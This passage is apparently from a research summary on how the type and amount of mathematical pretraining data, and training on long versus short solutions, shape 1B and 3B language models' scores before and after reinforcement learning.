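The kind of text mattered as well as the amount. In smaller trials with 20 billion tokens each, two collections of mathematical web pages raised the 3B model's starting scores by fairly similar amounts. RL then substantially improved the model trained on one collection but only marginally improved the other, which again repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

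Starting scores also did not reflect the full benefit of longer training. Checkpoints trained on an extra 70 billion and 100 billion tokens performed about equally before RL, but the one trained on 100 billion did better afterwards.

Training on long solutions helped the 3B model more than the 1B model. Before RL, the 3B version trained on long solutions averaged 23.5% on four tests, compared with 25.5% for the version trained on short solutions and 27.3% for the version trained on a mixture of both. After RL, it scored highest of the three. At 1B, the version trained on long solutions also started lowest, but it finished slightly behind the others. RL may therefore need a somewhat larger model to make good use of long reasoning, although two sizes are too few to show how large.
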